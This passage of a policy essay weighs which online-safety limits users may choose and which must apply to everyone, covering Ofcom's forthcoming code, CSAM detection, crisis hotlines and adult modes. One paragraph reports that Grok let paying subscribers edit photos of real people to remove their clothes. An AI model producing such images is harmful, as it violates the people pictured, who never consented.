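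The duty is not yet in force and will apply only once the code is final, according to Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation*. Ofcom expects to finish the code by mid-2027. Parliament must then consider it, and it takes effect 21 days after Ofcom issues it. LexBlog's *UK Online Safety Update* (2026) counts eleven platforms that will have to comply, all very large services on which users see other people's posts, such as Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. ChatGPT is not among them, and Ofcom has put its search function in a different category with different duties.

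Even once the duty is in force, it will do more to protect people who see abuse than people who are targeted by it. A man targeted by racist posts can hide them from himself, but his neighbours and employer may still read them.

### What users can decide and what must apply to everyone

It seems reasonable to let people choose a mode when the consequences fall mainly on them, and they understand the choice and can reverse it. On this view, adults can decide for themselves whether to see distressing posts, read erotica or put up with the inconvenience of Lockdown Mode for their own files. Children need someone else to make some of these choices.

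When a feature can harm people other than the user, its limits have to apply to every user. TechCrunch reported that Grok's paying subscribers could still edit photos of real people to remove their clothes. Charging for the feature reduced the number of people who could misuse it, but the people in the photos still had no say. Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes work to detect, block and report it, and making that protection optional would be absurd.

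An AI should also provide a minimum level of crisis help that no setting can remove, even though the person most at risk is the user. Someone who is suicidal may not have turned on a safe mode when they were calm. If they need a hotline, ChatGPT should give them one whether it classifies them as a minor or an adult.

Some people would leave more to the user. They argue that the principle of treating adults like adults applies to more than erotica, and that every universal limit restricts people with good reasons to cross it, such as a novelist writing about abuse. Such limits also give a few companies more power over what a billion people can read and make. On this view, punishing those who misuse an AI is better than restricting everyone in advance. But punishment works best when a court can undo the harm. A fake nude can spread through a school within an hour, and punishing the boy who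 made it won't remove it from other pupils' phones.

Others would leave users less choice. Common Sense Media wants under-18s kept off ChatGPT until OpenAI can offer a safe version, and OpenAI's advisers worried about how an adult mode would affect adults. The peers who wanted filters on by default argued, more moderately, that people in distress are badly placed to look for protection. Judging by Sky's figures, such a default would probably reach many people who would never have turned a filter on. It would do less for someone who turns the filter off to find the posts it hides.
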